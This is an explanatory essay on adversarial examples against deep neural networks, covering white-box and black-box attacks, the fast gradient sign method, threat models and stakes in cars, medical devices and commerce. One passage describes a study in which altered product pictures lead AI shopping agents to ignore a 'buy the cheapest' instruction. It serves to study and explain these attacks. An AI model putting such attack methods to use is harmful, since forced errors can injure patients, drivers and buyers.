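# The security risk of deployed deep neural networks, and why black-box attacks are studied

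## Deep networks and adversarial examples

A deep neural network is a computer model that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through many layers of adjustable numbers called weights. Training on data fixes the weights. These networks now recognise faces, read road signs and screen files for malware, and they can be very accurate on ordinary inputs. But an attacker can often create an adversarial example, an input altered so slightly that a person would still judge it correctly while the network gives a wrong answer, frequently with high confidence. Researchers distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the network's weights, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker has at most its answers. Companies often keep their weights secret, so the black-box case is closer to what an ordinary outsider would face.

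### How a network computes and learns

To a network that classifies photographs, the input x is a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in red, green and blue comes to 150,528 of them. The first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. The second layer does the same to the output of the first, and so on to the end. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, write the whole chain as

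F(x) = fₙ(θₙ, fₙ₋₁(θₙ₋₁, … f₂(θ₂, f₁(θ₁, x))))

where fᵢ is layer i and θᵢ its weights. The last layer produces a probability for every possible label, and the label with the highest probability is the network's answer.

A training program sets the weights, using a large collection of inputs with known correct labels and a loss, which is a single number for how wrong an output is. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. This is about 0.1 when that probability is 90 per cent, and 4.6 when it is 1 per cent. The program computes the gradient, which lists how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process over many batches of examples. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradient, starts at the output layer and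 works back towards the input, applying the chain rule at each layer.

Backpropagation can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed. This gradient shows how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. For anyone who has the weights, computing it takes about as much work as one training step, and most white-box attacks on deep networks use it.

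### What counts as an adversarial example

Let f(x) be the label that the network gives to an input x, and suppose that this label is correct. An adversarial example is an input x + η for which

f(x + η) ≠ f(x) and ‖η‖ ≤ ε.

Here η is the change, ‖η‖ is its size, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size the attacker may give the change. A common measure of size is the max norm, ‖η‖∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. An ordinary digital image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so when the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a budget of ε = 1/255 allows the attacker to change every value by one step.

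An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen in advance, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. A targeted attack is at least as hard, because every successful one also succeeds as an untargeted attack. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, calls the two kinds error-generic and error-specific, respectively, because older security research used "targeted" for attacks aimed at a particular user or service.

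Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They fixed a wrong label and looked for the smallest change to an image that would produce it while keeping every pixel value within its valid range. This is a good way to measure how sensitive a network is, but Biggio and Roli think it is the wrong way to judge security, because an attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works. Biggio, Corona and colleagues had explained why in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013). An input that only just crosses the boundary between two labels stops fooling the model as soon as the operator moves that boundary a little, so an attacker does better to use the largest change allowed to make the model confidently wrong.

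The budget is only a rough proxy for what a person would not notice. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out that shifting a whole picture up by one pixel can change many pixel values a great deal without any visible difference. Faint noise on a smooth, evenly coloured surface can be visible even when it is within the budget.

### Small changes that add up

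It is not obvious why a change too small to see should alter the output at all. Arithmetic on a much simpler model helps. This model has a single layer and two labels, and computes a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

with the answer "cat" if s is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose there are 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, and every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker may move each value by 1/255. The worst direction is easy to find: raise every value whose weight is positive and lower every value whose weight is negative. Each one then adds 0.01 × 1/255, about 0.00004, to the score. That is tiny, but all the contributions point the same way, and there are 150,528 of them:

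150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If every value moves by the same 1/255 but in a random direction, most of the contributions cancel. The remainder typically grows with the square root of the number of values. That square root is about 388, so the score moves by roughly 388 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

Many simple models use the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), to turn the score s into a probability of "cat". A score of −2.95 then means 95 per cent confidence in "dog". The worst-case shift raises the score to +2.95, which means 95 per cent confidence in "cat". The random shift changes each pixel by exactly the same amount as the worst-case shift, but moves the confidence by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

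*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general form of this argument. With n inputs, weights of average size m and a budget of ε per input, the score can move by εmn. The possible change therefore grows with the number of inputs, provided the weights do not shrink in proportion. With the weights and shift from the example, the score for a 28-by-28 picture of a handwritten digit would move by only 0.03.

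A deep network is not linear. Close to a given input, though, its loss changes roughly as a linear function would, with the gradient playing the part of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, θ the weights, y the correct label, and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the input. The "sign" function keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. The attacker computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. In a targeted version, the attacker instead lowers the loss for the chosen wrong label.

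The method worked on every kind of model in the paper's main tests. GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a photograph of a panda a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence after a change of ε = 0.007. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a one-layer model trained to tell 3s from 7s misread 1.6 per cent of the original digits and 99 per cent of the altered ones. A deeper network misread 89.4 per cent of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. The digit tests used ε = 0.25, a visible change equal to a quarter of the range from black to white. People can still read the altered digits because the originals are almost pure black and white.

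The fast gradient sign method is also crude because it takes a single step on a curved loss surface. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the error rate under this attack stays between about 63 and 69 per cent for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness steps. Projected gradient descent, a later method, takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the budget. Mucsányi and colleagues rate it much stronger than the one-step version. A network that withstands the fast gradient sign method may therefore still be vulnerable to stronger attacks.

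### Why accuracy on ordinary data is no guide

Developers usually report a network's accuracy on a test set, a sample of inputs from the same source as the training data. This accuracy is an average over inputs that nobody chose to cause errors. In the worked example, the chance that random signs all match the signs of the weights is one in 2 to the power 150,528, so in practice no test set will contain the worst-case image, but an attacker can compute it directly.

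Szegedy and colleagues compared the effects of random noise and deliberately chosen changes on a small digit-recognition network with a test error of 1.64 per cent. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, caused no errors on the training images, while chosen changes with an average size of 0.058 caused an error on every one. The search for these changes continued until each image was misclassified, so the 100 per cent error rate was guaranteed, and the important result is how small the changes were. When the researchers added noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, the network still labelled 51 per cent of those images correctly.

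High accuracy under random noise is thus not evidence of safety either. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting a model's accuracy against the size of the change an attacker can make to the input, because a classifier that is more accurate than another on clean data may be less accurate under attack.

Researchers still disagree about why training produces such weak directions. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted at the time. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the core assumption of that explanation. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and if the explanation were right, an image and its altered copy should lie on the same piece. They did not, and the path in the attack direction was less linear than a path in a random direction. The attack can still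 work, since the loss only has to rise along the path, but the linear explanation looks incomplete.

Another explanation is that networks behave well near realistic images and badly elsewhere. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) objects that adversarial examples also occur among realistic images, and attributes them to the very high dimension of the set of inputs that a network treats as one concept. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, see no consensus on the mechanism. They propose superposition as a candidate, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so that changing one concept disturbs others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed in artificial settings that superposition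 is enough to make networks vulnerable, and they offer it as a complement to the older explanations. The vulnerability itself is not in doubt, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still treats it as a systematic property of modern deep learning.

### Evasion and its early history

Security researchers call this kind of attack evasion. The attacker changes only the input to a model that has already been trained. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something wrong or acquires a hidden trigger. In model extraction, the attacker queries the model many times to build a copy of it. In model inversion, the attacker uses the model's outputs to reconstruct private data, such as a user's face or fingerprint.

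Evasion is older than deep learning. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game in which each change to a message counts against the spammer and each mistake counts against the filter's owner. Their standard filter added up evidence word by word, much like the linear score above, and missed 94 of 481 spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 harmless words per message, the filter missed all 481. A filter designed to account for the spammer's strategy missed only 93, though each side knew the other's parameters. A year later, Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption of perfect knowledge and showed how an attacker could learn enough about a linear filter to get past it.

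For some years researchers hoped that non-linear models would be safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025 per cent of malicious PDF files past a non-linear detector they had built. They suspected that the non-linearity protected it, but they had designed the attack with linear models in mind. In a paper with Biggio and colleagues the same year, they used the model's gradient to guide the attack instead. Their simulated attacker could add keywords to a PDF file but not remove any, since removal might break the file. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to evade a linear detector. Neural networks seemed much more robust at first, because their gradient was close to zero over large regions, which left the search without a direction. Adding a term to the search that moved the file towards legitimate examples allowed it to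 continue, and most of the apparent robustness disappeared.

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues found the same phenomenon while investigating what deep networks had learned, not while studying attacks. They looked for the smallest changes to an image that would alter its label. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the altered images looked untouched. These included a set of varied photographs, every one of which AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labelled "ostrich". Some of the altered images also fooled networks other than the one they were made for. The search was slow, but the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a method that needed only a single gradient computation. Work on the subject then grew so fast that Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers in two years, many of which, they say, rediscovered what spam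 and malware researchers already knew.

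## Where deep networks are deployed and what a forced error is worth

The altered images that AlexNet misclassified as ostriches harmed nobody. Whether adversarial examples matter outside the laboratory depends on what people use networks for. The argument that wider use raises the stakes has four premises: more decisions depend on deep networks, those networks share a weakness, somebody gains from a forced error (one an attacker causes on purpose), and no later check, such as a second sensor, a fixed rule or a person, catches the error before it does harm. All four must hold for the same use. A network that makes millions of decisions a day is a poor target if nobody gains from its mistakes or if a clerk checks every answer.

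Evtimov, Cui and colleagues observe in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that the vast majority of studies of attacks on neural networks examine the network on its own, without the product around it. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* that researchers had by then demonstrated adversarial examples for essentially every type of machine-learning model they had studied. Many developers also start from the same few public pre-trained networks, so their products are similar internally. But the same input will not fool every product. When Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four commercial car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, most attempts had no effect.

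The other premises vary widely between uses. In cars and clinics, an error can injure people who have no part in any dispute there may be. In banking, online shopping or spam filtering, money or access is usually at stake.

### Cars that read the road

Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, says it gives more than half a million rides a week across all its cities, as Sataua (2026) reported in November in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. In California alone, it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

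Networks that only assist a driver are far more widespread. Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 and found direct evidence that at least 13 use windscreen cameras to read traffic signs, though a brand may offer the feature on only some of its cars. Some systems display the sign to the driver, who can look at the road and disagree, while others slow down or stop the car by themselves.

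A car whose neural network misses a stop sign can hit another car at the junction. If the network misses a 25 mph sign, the car may speed past a school, and if it detects a sign where there is none, the car may brake hard in moving traffic. These errors could injure passengers, other drivers or children crossing the street.

It is much harder to say who would gain. A person who puts a specially printed sticker on a stop sign earns nothing from the crash. That leaves vandals, people with a grudge against a car company, terrorists and hostile states, and most of these have simpler means, such as stealing the sign. But a sticker could stay in place for longer than a theft would go unreported, because human drivers still see a normal stop sign. That matters to someone who wants to hurt the users of one company's cars. There may be few such people, but a single successful attack could kill someone.

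According to Sataua, Waymo calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Like accuracy on a test set, this figure is an average over situations that nobody arranged to cause a mistake, so it does not establish whether an attacker could force one. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also cautioned that the software keeps changing, so many of those miles were driven by versions that no longer exist.

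A robotaxi has many safeguards that act after any one network, including remote staff who can help when a car gets into difficulty, but serious errors can still get through. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and in a separate incident a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. The company had already made corrections after similar incidents in May.

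No attacker was involved, and Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The errors may not have begun with a network misreading the scene. Still, they are evidence that the rest of the system will not always compensate for a mistake, and three cars entering the same closure suggests how an error could repeat across a fleet running the same software. The episode also shows that errors can harm a company without injuring anyone, since Waymo lost its freeway service nationwide. A rival or someone betting against the share price could, in principle, want that outcome, and this is about as close to a commercial motive as an attack on a driving system is likely to have.

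### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and keeps a public list of those that use AI, which it updated on 4 September 2026 (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026). *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counted 1,614 devices on the list that month, including 1,230 for radiology and 154 for the heart and circulation. Mesko's yearly figures imply a total of about 150 at the end of 2018.

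These numbers are a rough guide to how many medical decisions depend on deep networks. FDA staff find the devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and the agency's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page states that the list is not comprehensive. But the earliest entries date from 1995, so some of the devices surely use methods older than deep networks. The list also does not show how many hospitals bought each device or whether doctors heed it.

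Most of the devices carry moderate risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). By Mesko's count, 1,553 of the 1,614 reached the market by a route that requires the maker to show the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A radiologist who looks at the same scan as the software may well notice a gross error, but a clinician does not always check the result. In April 2018 the FDA announced its first approval of an image-reading algorithm that makes a diagnosis without a clinician's input.

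A forced error could send a healthy person to surgery or leave a cancer untreated. Little is known about how often wrong outputs lead to harm, even when the errors are accidental, so any estimate of the harm from an attack is an extrapolation from scant data. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every AI medical device cleared up to early December 2025 and found evaluations of outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions for only three.

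As with cars, few people profit from a stranger's wrong diagnosis unless the diagnosis decides a payment. An insurer might use a skin-cancer classifier to decide whether to pay for removing a mole, which would give a clinic that wants the fee a reason to fool it. The model would be the same, but its use would be commercial rather than safety-related. The FDA list is also a poor guide to commercial uses in medicine, because Congress excluded software for the administrative support of a health care facility from the definition of a medical device. A hospital's billing software can therefore rely on machine learning without appearing on the list.

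### Where money or access is at stake

Commercial uses have more obvious attackers. The table leaves out medicine, where the two kinds of use overlap.

| Use | Who would attack | What the attacker gains | What the error costs others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face and identity checks | An impostor; a person on a watch list | Access to an account or a payment; anonymity | Stolen money; an innocent person under suspicion |
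| Malware filters | A criminal group or a spy | A program running on the victim's computer | Lost data, ransom, repairs |
| Payment and loan screening | A fraudster | Money | Losses for the bank and its customers |
| Spam filters | An advertiser or a phisher | Messages that reach the inbox | Wasted time, stolen passwords |
| Content moderation | A person who posts banned material | An audience | Distress or danger to viewers and to the people shown |
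| Speech interfaces | An impostor, or someone who plays a hidden command | Access to an account or a device | Theft, actions the owner did not want |
| Shopping agents | A merchant | A sale, often at a higher margin | A buyer who pays too much |

Most of these attackers also lose little when an attempt fails. A spammer may still make money if one message in a thousand gets through, and a person whose banned video is removed can upload another version. Tampering with road signs is harder to repeat, because the attacker has to be in the street each time.

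A forced error in these settings tends to do more damage than an accidental one. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) gives the example of a loan that a model should have refused. An ordinary borrower may return the money, or a court may compel repayment. An attacker will have arranged to move the money to a country that does not cooperate in recovering it, so the loss can be orders of magnitude larger. A bank that judges its model only by the average cost of past mistakes will miss this difference.

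However, attackers with a strong motive to fool a system don't necessarily use adversarial examples. Raff and colleagues describe a fraud in which criminals obtained $77 million through a Chinese government tax system that checked faces. The criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes, which could fool a person as well as a network. The case is good evidence of how much a false match can be worth, but it tells us very little about small, calculated changes to an image. Raff and colleagues also think the tax office could have prevented much of the fraud by using fingerprints, or by registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key.

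Malware writers have good reason to evade anti-virus filters, and they can buy many anti-virus products and test their files against them at home. But Raff and colleagues consider it easier to use a packer, a common tool that disguises a program's code, than to compute an adversarial file. They also note that an attack on one company's spam filter fooled its machine-learning model but did not affect the filter's other parts.

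Some attacks backfire when a person is watching. Researchers have printed a sticker that, when worn on a hat, stops a face-recognition model from recognising the wearer. Raff and colleagues object that such a conspicuous sticker signals an attempt to hide and may draw more scrutiny, and that an operator could crop it out of the picture. Their objection is fair at a staffed gate but weaker for the many cameras whose pictures nobody looks at. They also discuss a sound that an impostor plays while talking so that a speech system accepts the wrong voice. This attack seemed to need a room of known size and a fixed distance to the microphone, and the operator could block most attempts by accepting only registered phones.

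Shopping agents, the newest entry in the table, are AI systems that look at a screen, compare products and place orders for a user. A merchant can attack one without breaking into anything, because sellers routinely upload their own product pictures. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) tested whether such a picture could make an agent ignore the price. Each of its 200 scenarios, drawn from three shopping sites, paired a cheap item with an expensive one and gave the agent an instruction such as "buy the cheapest". The attack altered only the picture of the expensive item, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255.

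When the attacker had full access to the models inside two agents, the attack made the agents choose the expensive item about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for unaltered pictures. Qian and Kang then showed three commercial models from 2024 pictures prepared on open-weight models. The commercial models chose the expensive item in 35 to 41 per cent of scenarios, compared with 2 per cent without the attack. Adding a plain "Best Deal" label to the picture, which needs no mathematics, achieved 13 to 19 per cent.

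The test was easier for the attacker than a real shop would be. Each model made a single choice from a screenshot, and the attacker was assumed to know the page layout, which a merchant may not. The paper therefore does not present its figures as success rates for live purchases. In the setting with full access, a design that verified the choice before acting, combined with a more robust image encoder, cut the attack's success rate to below 10 per cent but lost some accuracy on ordinary pages. A shop's listed price is also text that a simple rule can compare with the user's limit, so for many purchases a developer could easily add the missing downstream check. A check would be harder to add where the user asks for something that only the picture shows, such as a well-made chair.

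Raff and colleagues' assessment of who is most at risk roughly matches the table. They see banks as under continuous threat because the rewards for attackers are high, and governments as a special case because their adversaries include other states with enormous resources. They also include successful suppliers of models that other companies build into their products, since one compromise could affect all the suppliers' customers. For most other companies, they expect attackers to find easier methods than attacking a model.

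### Altering a medical scan

An attacker who altered a medical scan could hide a tumour or make a healthy patient appear to have one. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) trained three classifiers modelled on the best of the time, one each for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in photographs of skin. White-box and black-box attacks were both highly successful. In an example that the group published in *Science* the following year, a network classified a mole as benign with more than 99 per cent confidence. After a change to the image too faint to see, it classified the mole as malignant with 100 per cent confidence.

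The 2018 paper gave several reasons why medicine might be more exposed than other fields. Hospitals take scans in standard positions and lighting, so an altered scan does not have to fool the network from many angles, as an altered road sign does. Specialists often disagree about borderline cases, so an attacker who picks them leaves no obvious mistake for a reviewer to find. Hospitals are also slow to replace software. As late as 2013, most still recorded diagnoses with a coding scheme published in 1978, although a revision came out in 1990.

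In *Science* in 2019, Finlayson and colleagues warned chiefly about money. They pointed to medical fraud, which they described as a $250 billion industry, and to the common practice of upcoding, in which a provider bills for a more expensive service than the one it performed. Some of this behaviour is not dishonest. A professional society for hormone specialists advised doctors treating patients with obesity to bill for the conditions that make up "metabolic syndrome", such as high blood pressure, rather than for the syndrome itself, which insurers were likely to refuse. The codes are accurate, but the doctor chooses them for their effect on the insurer's decision.

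Insurers have since had more reason to automate that decision. The review *The Evolution of Automated Medical Billing With Artificial Intelligence* cites studies in which fraudulent claims fell by up to 20 to 30 per cent after AI-based screening began. If the screening works that well, it takes income away from the people it catches, and some of them will look for a way round it.

Finlayson and colleagues imagined how this contest might lead to altered images. Suppose an insurer pays to remove a mole only if a melanoma classifier confirms the diagnosis. A dishonest clinic could first submit a picture of another patient's melanoma. The insurer could respond by checking that the picture belongs to the right patient, which is feasible because images of skin, retinas and chests are often distinctive enough to identify a person. The clinic could then use the right patient's own picture and add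 an invisible change to make the classifier report melanoma. Finlayson and colleagues noted that nobody had yet found such an attack in health care.

Raff and colleagues argued in 2025 that an intruder who wants to change a patient's diagnosis would need considerably less effort to alter the patient's record than to alter a scan. Altering the scan would require reaching it inside the hospital's systems and changing it without anyone noticing. The researchers add that criminals who attack hospitals today mostly use ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays, because an adversarial attack would earn them less for more work.

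This reply is convincing against an outsider who wants to harm a patient, because the false record would mislead the doctors directly and the intruder would not need to know anything about the network. It works less well against the dishonest clinic, which takes the photograph itself and already controls the record, so it has no system to break into. The insurer in the example asks for a picture because it does not trust the clinic's written record. The 2019 article also raises the case of a drug company, which would be in a similar position if a regulator let an algorithm judge a trial from images taken before and after treatment.

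But both cases depend on an algorithm deciding the payment or the approval from an image. In 2019 insurers were only beginning to ask for images in support of claims. As long as a well-chosen billing code is enough to get a claim paid, altering an image is wasted effort. This probably explains the lack of known cases better than any strength in the classifiers. The risk would grow if insurers came to rely on image checks, even if the networks stayed the same.

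Finlayson and colleagues did not want hospitals to wait for networks that resist every attack, since the delay could harm patients more than the attacks would. They suggested a modest precaution that requires no change to the network. The camera or scanner would compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the image, at the moment of capture, and an investigator could later check it against the image that reached the algorithm to detect any change made in between. This would stop an intruder in the hospital's network or a clinic that edits its pictures afterwards, but not a clinic that manipulates the picture as it is taken. A dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle, and rotating an image to a particular angle can be enough to fool a classifier.

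## White-box, black-box and the cases in between

The dishonest clinic in the insurance example controls the photograph but has probably never seen the insurer's classifier. It may not know which network the insurer uses, and it learns from a claim only whether the insurer pays. A researcher testing the same classifier in a laboratory can read every weight. Both might try to get a harmless mole classified as a melanoma, but the researcher's success rate would be a poor estimate of the clinic's.

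### The four parts of a threat model

Security researchers distinguish such cases with a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes it in four parts: goal, knowledge, capability and strategy.

The clinic wants the system to give a particular wrong answer about a particular picture. Biggio and Roli group attackers' goals by the type of security violation. An integrity violation gets the attacker's input past the system while everything else works normally. An availability violation disrupts the service for its legitimate users, and a privacy violation exposes information about the model, its training data or its users. The clinic's goal is an integrity violation, as it is for most attackers who use adversarial examples.

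Capability is what the attacker can access or change. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists six capabilities, including control over the training data, the model's parameters and the source code. The clinic controls none of these three. It can only change the inputs to a finished model, which is enough for evasion. It also has slow query access, meaning it can submit inputs and receive the model's predictions. Changes to inputs are also limited, because a picture must still look like the patient's mole and malware must still run.

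Strategy is how the attacker chooses an input, given everything else. Biggio and Roli treat this as an optimisation problem, which for a single input x comes to

x* = arg max G(x′, K), with x′ in Φ(x).

Φ(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the attacker can use, and K is the attacker's knowledge. G measures how well an altered version serves the attacker's goal, as far as the attacker can tell from K, and "arg max" picks the version for which G is largest. The researcher has the weights and can compute G exactly. The clinic has to estimate G, either from its own model or from the insurer's earlier decisions. Two attackers with the same goal and the same ability to alter the picture may therefore need different methods.

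### Definitions by knowledge

Šrndić and Laskov, who worked on the early PDF attacks, split an attacker's knowledge of a model into the training data, the features and the algorithm. Features are the properties of an input that the model uses, such as the pixel values of a photograph or the keywords in a PDF file. Biggio and Roli list the trained weights separately and write the attacker's knowledge as K = (D, X, L, w), where D is the training data, X the features, L the learning algorithm and w the weights. In the table, a hat over a letter means that the attacker has only an approximation of that component.

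| Attack | K | What the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | (D, X, L, w) | Everything |
| Grey-box, known type of model | (D̂, X, L, ŵ) | The features and the type of model, plus similar data |
| Grey-box, unknown type of model | (D̂, X, L̂, ŵ) | The features, plus similar data |
| Black-box | (D̂, X̂, L̂, ŵ) | Approximations of everything |

The grey-box attackers get their ŵ by training a substitute model on data they have collected themselves.

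The black-box row has approximations instead of blanks because Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks a model with no knowledge of it. Someone trying to fool a network that classifies pictures of animals knows that its developers trained it on such pictures and that its features are pixels. For other kinds of input, the attacker may have to find out what kind of features the model uses. Some malware detectors, for example, run a program and monitor its behavior. Adding code that never executes won't affect such a detector, so an attacker who doesn't know what kind of features it uses may waste every attempt.

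For attacks on deep networks, knowing the weights matters far more than knowing anything else about the model. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels depends on the architecture, the weights and the input, and an attacker can compute it without the training data. Many researchers therefore distinguish white-box from black-box attacks only by whether the attacker has the architecture and weights. NIST's definition of a white-box attack also requires the training data, and it counts an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the data as grey-box. That includes anyone who attacks an open-weight model whose developer kept the data secret, even though they can compute the same gradient as the developer. For evasion, the definition based on architecture and weights is more useful.

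"Grey-box" can also cover opposite situations. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), which studies systems that recognise a radio transmitter by its signal, defines one grey-box attacker who has the model but not the data, and another who has only the data. An attacker with the model can compute gradients immediately, while one with only the data must first train a substitute and hope it resembles the target.

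### One term for many attackers

Researchers disagree even more about "black-box". Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. In one paper, a black-box attacker had no data to train a substitute model. In another, by Suya and others, a black-box attacker already had trained models for the same task. Suya and others also wrote, in a single sentence, that the attacker had no access to the target model and that the attacker had access to it through an API, the interface programs use to send it inputs. *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a 2018 lecture, had already criticised inconsistent use of the term and asked researchers to specify what access they gave the attacker.

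Apruzzese and colleagues recommend replacing the box terms with a description of the attacker's knowledge as perfect, limited or zero, and naming the component it applies to. This would be clearer, but the field has not adopted it, and NIST still used the box terms in 2025.

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, classified 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers along four dimensions, the first being whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt. A malware writer who cannot query the victim's filter gets only one attempt, with no feedback beforehand. An attacker who can send queries learns from each answer, but fees, rate limits or the fear of attracting attention may limit the number of queries.

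Attack settings also differ in how much information the model returns for each query. A face check may return only "match" or "no match", which is label-only feedback. Google's Cloud Vision service chooses among tens of thousands of labels and returns confidence scores for the few most likely ones. A model with few labels may return a score for every label. Suppose that a slight change to a photograph lowers the model's confidence in "cat" from 0.62 to 0.60. An attacker who sees the scores learns that the change helped, but one who sees only the label gets "cat" both times and learns almost nothing.

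The other two dimensions are the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data. Quality is how much this data overlaps with the target's training data, in the kinds of image, the labels or both. The overlap may be complete if the developer trained on a public collection, partial if only some of the training images were public, or absent. Quantity is whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model. Someone attacking a face-recognition system might have high-quality data but very little of it, such as a handful of pictures taken under the right conditions. Everyday photographs, which an attacker could download in huge numbers, would be low-quality data for attacking a medical classifier.

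Pre-trained models complicate this part of the scheme. An attacker who downloads a substitute model may have no data but still benefits from the data it was trained on. In such cases, Suya and colleagues record the data quantity as zero and judge the data quality by the downloaded model's training data.

Three levels of data quality, two of data quantity and four of model access (no queries, label only, top scores, all scores) make 24 combinations. The survey found no attacks for 12 of them. In eight of those 12, the attacker has plenty of data, but it resembles the target's data only partly or not at all. Suya and colleagues think this may be the most relevant case in practice, because anyone can collect images from the internet but few people can sample from a company's private data.

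They also found only one attack designed for a service that returns its top few scores, although commercial services commonly do this. They adapted a leading attack that normally needs all the scores to work with only the highest. The adapted attack clearly beat the existing one, but a label-only attack mostly did better than both, despite using less information. An attacker who sees a score can always ignore it, so extra feedback cannot make the best possible attack worse. The result therefore shows that attacks for this setting are undeveloped. It does not show that a company can safely reveal its top score.

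Differences in access also distort comparisons between attacks. Suya and colleagues found that some papers had compared a new attack with older ones that worked from less information. When they gave one older attack the substitute models it had lacked, the claim that the new attack was better no longer held.

### Open, closed and invisible systems

The survey's dimensions describe access to a model, but attackers usually deal with a whole product. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system open if its source code is public, as with the driver-assistance software OpenPilot or the language model GPT-2. A closed system returns outputs for users' inputs but doesn't let them inspect its code or components. Anyone can freely use some closed systems, such as Google Translate, while others, such as Clarifai's image-recognition service, restrict use.

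In an invisible system, the people whose behaviour the model classifies may not know that it has done so. Any feedback may come late or depend partly on other systems. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. To find out whether the detector had flagged a page, a phisher would have to subscribe to the security company's product, visit the page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist. If it does not appear, the page may have evaded the detector, or the phisher may not have waited long enough. A clinic would have similar trouble working out how the insurer's mole classifier had labelled a picture, because a refused claim could be due to the picture, the paperwork or a rule about that type of treatment.

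A system can be invisible to some users and visible to others. A company's network administrators can read every alarm from their intrusion detector, while an employee whose traffic it inspects may notice nothing. An attacker with an administrator's account would therefore get much better feedback than one with an ordinary employee's account.

A deployed product can include more than the model. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that an attacker may know the model perfectly but know nothing about the preprocessing that changes each input before it reaches the model. Such an attacker has white-box access to the model but only limited knowledge of the system.

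### Hard cases

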